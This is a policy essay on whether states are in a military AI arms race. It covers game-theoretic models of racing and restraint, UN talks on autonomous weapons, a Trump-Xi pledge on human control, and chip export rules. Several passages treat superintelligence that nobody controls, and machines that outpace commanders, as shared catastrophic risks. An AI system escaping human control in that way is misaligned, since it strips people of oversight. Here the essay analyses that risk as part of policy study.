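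The model describes a race to build one decisive system, in which the first AI ends the contest and a disaster hurts everyone. Arms buying is different because states buy many systems over many years, the second-best air defence still shoots down aircraft, and a malfunction usually harms only the people nearby. The 50% is therefore not a forecast about drones. Armstrong and colleagues show which way the incentives push, and that fewer competitors, less hostility, shared technology and joint projects would help.

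### The critics

Some critics object to the term "arms race" because it does not fit the spending. Scharre applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military budgets grow abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth was 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%. Bloomberg Government, a research service, counted $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the DoD's fiscal 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. Doubling that amount in a year would have raised the department's total spending by only 0.7%, far less than the growth seen in an arms race.

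The calculation also shows that Wallace's definition would miss the early years of a real contest over almost any new technology, because such technologies start as a small share of a military budget. Measured alone, American plans for military AI research grew abnormally fast around 2020, and the DoD's request for fiscal 2027, which Congress has not approved in full, is more than ten times the $5 billion. Scharre's conclusion was sound for total spending in 2021 but is less secure for 2026. Nobody outside China can properly test Chinese spending against Wallace's definition.

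Scharre worries that rivals will skimp on testing, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, as an example of the danger. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The case is strong evidence that armed forces cut corners on new technology. But the pressure came from a budget timetable, not a foreign rival, so a race would add to an existing habit.

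Other pressures work against a race. Commanders want weapons they can trust and often accept heavier or slower equipment than civilians use because it breaks less.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, propose a different name, a "geopolitical innovation race". The paper is a German summary of *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a 2025 article that they wrote with Daniel Lambach. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU and found four ways in which these differ from the picture of an arms race:

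- The governments move between treating AI as a contest with one winner and treating it as something from which everyone can gain.
- They present themselves as managers of networks of companies, universities and agencies, not as single actors.
- They want wealth and status as well as security.
- They leave open what AI is for. Chinese papers occasionally mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but all three governments mostly describe AI as a general technology.

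This matches the strategies of 2016 to 2019, which give far more space to health care and jobs than to weapons. Public strategy papers are a limited source, though, because governments write them partly to reassure, and those the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021. The Department of War memo, in which Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race", would not fit this pattern well.

Other critics think that talk of a race is harmful whether or not it is accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to separate the dangers of race rhetoric from those of a real race, which include corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the race metaphor creates a security dilemma. An American official who announces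 a race and raises spending gives China evidence of hostile intent, and China's response then seems to confirm the announcement. In the two-state game, such talk makes each side think the other is less likely to hold back. This can start a race in the coordination version, but in the prisoner's dilemma the states would race anyway.

Arbel and Tokson also reject the claim that the advantage goes to whoever is first. They point out that military AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing. Knowledge also spreads, so the leader's progress helps the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last because they depend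 on factories and skills that are hard to copy, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. Their evidence is therefore strong for software but weak for the computing power it depends on.

Some of the people who say there is a race also gain from it. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" and found that one common criticism concerned these interests. Technology firms can cite the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, and defence contractors can cite it to argue for contracts. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false.

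### The reply that competition is real

People who believe in the competition can accept much of this. Whether "arms race" is the right term matters little to them if rivals are buying military AI, and the PLA's purchase notices show that China is. Horowitz, whom He and Heeks cite, thought that China and Russia were investing in AI to change the balance of power, and feared that the United States would take its superiority for granted, as Britain's navy had done with aircraft carriers. Scharre agrees that the competition is real and compares the problem to nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, where knowing the dangers did not oblige anyone to disarm alone.

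Those who say states are in a military AI race argue mainly that restraint would be one-sided. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes this remark and disputes it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, until scientists agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports this exchange.

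The reply is right about one-sided restraint, since holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome for a state. But this is true in both versions of the two-state game, so it doesn't show whether *joint* restraint is possible. That depends on whether a state would rather race alone or hold back together with its rival. The Alibaba example also relies on the claim that civilian money is military money, because Alibaba is a commercial company and its announcement was about a commercial product.

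It is also unclear which country has a lead to give up. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington policy centre CEPA, warns that statistics can be found to support any story, though it finds that on balance they suggest an American lead. A leader has more room for caution than a follower. Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States should keep competing, but cautiously, by aiming for AI that is reliable and safe as well as powerful and by regulating it the way it regulates medicines or cars.

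### When restraint serves a state's own interest

Since late 2024, several researchers have asked whether self-interested states would voluntarily hold back from racing. Most of this work concerns superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking at most tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A race could provoke a war between great powers, produce a system that nobody controls, or undermine democracy in the winning country. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", a kind of coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

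Abraham and colleagues turn this into a condition that one can calculate. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards AGI. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

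(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. If both governments put the cost of the danger below 2, they race. If both put it above 2, a joint normal pace is stable, provided that each trusts the other.

In the repeated version of the RAND game, AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to come soon and ordinary AI brings good returns in the meantime, because a country that cheats loses years of those benefits when its rival responds. The threat of retaliation only works if cheating is visible, so both countries need a way to verify what the other is doing. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026)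 likewise finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if a state expects catastrophe to be *k* times as bad as victory would be good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of a Chinese victory cannot by itself turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Governments can still disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how much victory is worth.

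Roussel and colleagues let the states' chances of winning differ and assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. They then calculate the ratio of the harm from catastrophe to the value of a safe win at which each state prefers to pause. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and both know fairly well what building superintelligence requires, both race when the ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, and above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both are equally careful, a joint pause requires a ratio of about 2.8, because the state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

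They also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, so a pause is becoming more plausible. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters by scientists and President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump cancelled that order in one of his first acts after returning to office, as Arbel and Tokson note, so it is poor evidence for a lasting trend. Hegseth clearly weighed the risks differently. In September 2026, however, the heads of several leading American AI companies supported slowing the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools for such a slowdown. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

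*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Running ahead of safety exposes both to a constant threat of disaster. When the threat is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither company gains by changing course. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. What counts as low or high depends on how much both companies give up by slowing down. Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 30% a year and that safety advances at 60% of top speed. Keeping pace with safety then costs them 12 percentage points of growth a year, so joint restraint is worth more to them than a joint race if the yearly risk of disaster is above roughly 12%.

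They then let the companies hide their newest systems for a while, as real companies do. Restraint becomes harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, where secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to restraint because both governments classify their most advanced military projects.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their advice does not depend on which game best describes the race. It also doesn't require trusting China, but the security dilemma remains because China may not be able to tell these preparations from an attempt to gain the upper hand.

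These models rely mainly on the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, and much military AI carries no such risk. If software that sorts drone video fails, the damage is local, so a state that buys it early has little reason to wait for its rival. The nearest equivalent in ordinary warfare is the shared danger created by speed. Scharre describes two armed forces that each hand more decisions to machines because the other has done so, until battles move faster than commanders can follow. Both sides would then have less control over whether a fight spreads. Automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets, where a regulator can halt trading, but no such authority exists between states at war. If both governments believe they would lose control in this way, each has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of such decisions, provided it expects the other to do the same.

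## What follows for rules on military AI

Fear of losing a military AI race leads some governments to seek agreed limits before competition weakens safety, and others to refuse limits because they expect rivals to break them. In February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. He told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

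### One race, two conclusions

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), see the race to build autonomous weapons as a reason to agree on rules quickly. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval. "A race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway," they warned in a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Once an army has bought such weapons and trained its units around them, giving them up is much harder than never adopting them. Activists say that some forces have already used drones of this kind, though not yet on a large scale.

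The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers is a precedent for acting early. Governments agreed to it before any army had used the lasers widely, and it has largely held. But nobody expected blinding lasers to win a war, whereas a drone that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. A state that expects to gain more by developing such weapons has no reason to agree to a ban just because the matter is urgent.

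After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because China wanted to stop American progress, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The underlying worry is that a rule slows the state that obeys it while a rival cheats and catches up.

That worry is strongest for limits where cheating would be hard to detect and could decide a battle, such as a ban on drones that attack without approval. It is weak for limits that a state would want to keep whatever its enemy did. For example, an army that tests whether its software mistakes ambulances for supply trucks ends up with a better weapon even if the other side never runs such a test.

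Countries may also refuse because they think they are ahead, rather than because they fear falling behind. Trump said in September that the United States was leading "by at least a year" and gave that lead as his reason for sharing little: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Does giving up safeguards win the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the case against limits on its own terms. He asks whether a state that drops its safety rules to go faster gets the security it was promised, and he calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules seriously slow innovation, and the lead makes the country safer overall.

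Abiri argues that all three are false. On the lead, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On the drag, he draws largely on research into environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. On safety, he expects deregulation first to help hostile states with cyberattacks and disinformation, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and finally to encourage states to deploy very powerful AI that they cannot control.

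The best reply is that a narrow gap between two countries' chatbots does not imply a narrow gap between their armed forces. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even a lead of a few months could matter in cyberattacks, because a state whose model finds software flaws first can repair its own networks, or break into someone else's, before its rival has a comparable model. If AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could also grow.

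Abiri's point about rapid spread also implies that a state's domestic rules can't keep a capability from rivals, if they will have it within months whatever the state does. Abiri can answer that the rules would still prevent accidents at home and, because capabilities spread so quickly, would do little lasting damage to the state's position.

His argument refutes the promise of a durable lead in software, but it does not show that a temporary lead is worthless. The evidence on how much rules slow development comes mostly from industries unlike weapons development. His argument also concerns rules for AI in general. The closest military equivalents are the testing and approval rules that the Pentagon's "Barrier Removal Board" has been able to waive since January 2026, and nobody has published good evidence on how much delay those rules cause.

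### Why civilian origins make control hard

If two governments wanted to limit military AI, their inspectors would have trouble deciding where to go. The basic methods come from universities, and companies train the large models in data centres that also serve banks and online shops. A language model that summarises medical records can also summarise intercepted messages. The work becomes distinctly military only late in development, when engineers adapt a model with secret data and connect it to a sensor or a weapon, and they do this on computers that no armed force will open to a rival.

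Nor can governments solve the problem by banning the research, because a ban would fall mainly on civilian scientists.

Nuclear and chemical technologies are dual-use too. Reactors produce both electricity and plutonium, and the chemical thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Governments responded by having inspectors track the materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures uranium and plutonium at declared plants, compares the results with the operators' records, and uses seals and cameras between visits. It treats about eight kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors visit them. Both systems have failed at times, as when Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme before 1991, but they give inspectors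 materials to measure and a list of sites to visit. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes, and copying it leaves no shortage for inspectors to detect.

Human control is just as hard to inspect. A drone that asks its operator before firing may differ from one that doesn't only in a setting, which could be changed after an inspection. Armed forces could keep records of who approved each strike, but they would also control those records. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause in building superintelligence could suit rival states, but they accept that an agreement might still be impractical without ways to verify it.

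The advanced chip is the nearest thing AI has to uranium. Few factories can make one, and officials can count them.

### Limits on use: the UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

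Support for a treaty is broad in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on the subject, according to *UN* (2025), a news release from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. On 29 October 2026 a similar vote, this time in favour of negotiating rules, passed 163 to 5, with the United States and Israel joining the opponents. China was among nine countries that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

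An expert group had finished three years of preparatory work in September. Its report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that these removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The cuts matter for technology with civilian origins because engineers settle most of a weapon's behaviour in the laboratory and on the test range, before rules that cover only a commander's use of the weapon would apply.

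The treaty's review conference in November was to decide what came next. Seven countries, publicly led by Brazil, proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. Washington had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted one year. The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, calling it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

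Russia did most of the blocking. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction from the first day, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. In the same account, China and Iran were willing to accept a new protocol, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the arms developers that preferred a non-binding agreement. But the account also describes European and NATO countries as open to a protocol, so the position of several of these developers is unclear.

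China may give up little by supporting a binding instrument. It favours one "when conditions have matured", a stance that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, regards as calculated ambiguity. In 2018 China also proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons to be banned. It covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few generals want such weapons.

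The ICRC's proposal is wider. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly, and it would restrict the rest. In its advocacy paper, the ICRC stresses that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. For example, an anti-missile system that fires at incoming rockets by itself could stay in service under restrictions.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would miss a large part of military AI, because it would cover weapons that act alone and not software that advises people. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If an officer approves each target, the system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to review the target. A rule on how much time and information the officer must have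 would cover more of current practice, but it would be even harder for outsiders to verify.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, without the countries that block it there, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. That would produce a stronger text. But the treaty is meant to slow a race between the United States, Russia and China, and all three stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

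### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two largest military AI powers have made a smaller promise to each other. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the contest for technological supremacy. The account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

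The Trump administration made the Shenzhen promise three weeks after voting against the UN resolution, so it evidently does not object to every limit. The promise is easy to keep, because a president who orders an attack has put a human into the decision, even if every drone in it then picks its own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have also yet to define a "major" operation. The promise is probably most valuable in the rarest and worst case, where a machine might start a war between the two countries, because both have good reason to keep it then even if no one is watching.

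### Voluntary commitments

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it pledge to review new weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

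The declaration covers much more of military AI than the UN talks do, since it applies to planning and logistics software as well as weapons. It achieves this breadth by asking for good practice and letting each state judge its own, without inspections. Outsiders can see whether a government has published a policy, but not whether military units follow it.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague the same month. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The signatories included Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine,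 but not the United States or China.

One reason for the fall was tension between Washington and its European allies, which made some delegations wary of signing anything jointly. Another was the content. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, although the text had no legal force. If so, some of the earlier support depended on the commitments being vague.

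Ukraine signed while it was fighting a war with drones. Either the principles are compatible with fast wartime innovation, which would answer the complaint that countries that follow rules will lose wars, or they require so little that nobody has to change anything. The published principles are consistent with both explanations.

Voluntary promises are also easy to drop. The country that wrote the 2023 declaration now lists testing rules among the possible "blockers" to faster military AI. Governments keep creating new forums, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes another that came out of recent UN discussions. But the two leading powers are absent from the latest text, and a new forum does little to change that.

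### Limits on flow: chips

Where no agreement on military AI is in sight, a state can try to restrict its rival's access to the technology needed for it. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022, citing China's military modernisation. A year later it extended the rules to less powerful chips and more countries, and added 13 organisations involved in AI to its export blacklist, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

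These rules covered the export of chips but did not clearly cover renting them. A Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on American chips that it was not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Russia or about 20 other places. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 1,000 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 16,000.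 The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere, so it does not need China's consent, but allies still matter. Ten countries, including Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, have signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, are not among the ten.

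Chips are easier to check than software, but officials mostly check paperwork. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre vets its customers and who owns them, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. Singapore-based Megaspeed International suggests how slow this process can be. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 for suspected export violations, but in November 2026 Bessent was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

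The legal basis for the new rule is also in doubt. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, treats the new rule as an apparent expansion of the department's powers.

The chip rules also restrict customers by nationality far more than by purpose, so a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese missile designer face the same barrier. The main civilian exception covers systems that recommend products and videos, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An exception based on purpose brings back the old problem of checking what the chips are used for.

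The threshold is too high to affect many battlefield uses. Engineers can train software that spots vehicles in drone video on a few dozen chips or fewer. The rules constrain the largest models, whose military value could be great but is less certain. Even for these models the policy is not strict, because the US government still licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, to China.

### Limits on flow: institutions and people

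The American export blacklist, called the Entity List, names organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. It includes several of the Chinese universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. It also includes organisations listed for reasons other than military ties, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the Commerce Department added in 2019 over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang.

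Companies restricted by name can evade the rules through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). When a government trades a security measure for better commercial terms, the measure looks more like a bargaining chip than a safety rule. The extension would also have covered only declared ownership, so suppliers could have avoided it by hiding who owns them.

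People carry knowledge too, and in May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation that bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they have ties to an institution that supports military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden left the proclamation in place. Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The consular officers who apply it can check where an applicant studied, but not what the applicant will do with a doctorate ten years later.

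Critics of all these measures complain that they confirm to rivals that they are in a race. Chinese planners can read a chip ban justified by China's military modernisation as proof of hostile intent, and respond by building their own industry. This seems to be happening, since Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's effort to make its own chips. If that effort succeeds, the United States will lose its control over chips, the one ingredient of AI it could count and withhold.

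The other complaint is about open science. The visa rule judges applicants by their university, so it can exclude someone who has never done military work. It also does not restrict access to published papers. A student it turns away may stay at the same defence university, where the PLA can hire them more easily.

Supporters of the controls reply that the danger is real. The PLA's own award notices name civilian universities and young private companies among its AI suppliers, so selling to a civilian Chinese customer can mean equipping the military. The notices are good evidence of a military link, and they justify measures against the institutions they name. They are a much weaker justification for rules that cover a whole country, because most Chinese companies and students are not named in them, and they cannot show how much American chips or American training contributed to what the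 PLA bought. The reply doesn't address the complaint that the controls confirm the race. The controls may slow the PLA for some years and also make a later agreement harder to reach.

### Openness

Governments could also try to reduce the fear behind the race by disclosing more to each other. The simplest step would be for each to publish the share of its public AI research money that goes to defence. This would not limit what they fund, but it would replace guesses, like the $70 billion once attributed to China's government, that can start a race neither side wanted.

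No group of states has agreed to do this. The United States already publishes far more than China does. The UN's yearly request for figures on military spending, which China began answering in 2007, is a partial precedent. Foreign analysts still doubt China's totals, but they can at least check a published number against purchase notices.

Governments would need a common definition of military AI research before they could report what share of their funding goes to it. Two American research teams, working without one, reached very different estimates of that share for the same Chinese programmes. Governments would also be wiser to publish their spending and rules than the performance of their AI systems, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors who know exactly how close their rivals are take more risks.

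Shared testing standards would reveal less than most officials fear, since an armed force can describe how it tests a system without disclosing the results. Two armies could agree, for example, to test software in bad weather and against deliberate deception before using it near a border, since each would benefit if the other's drones did not cross by mistake. The A Coruña principles endorse robust testing, but the deletions from the September report in Geneva suggest that Russia and the United States do not want an international text on reliability.

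Talks between armed forces have moved further. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. The model dates from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. Their naval officers then met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not require either side to open its ships to inspection or trust the other's intentions.

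A military hotline could settle whether a drone was ordered to fire, a question that AI makes more dangerous, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
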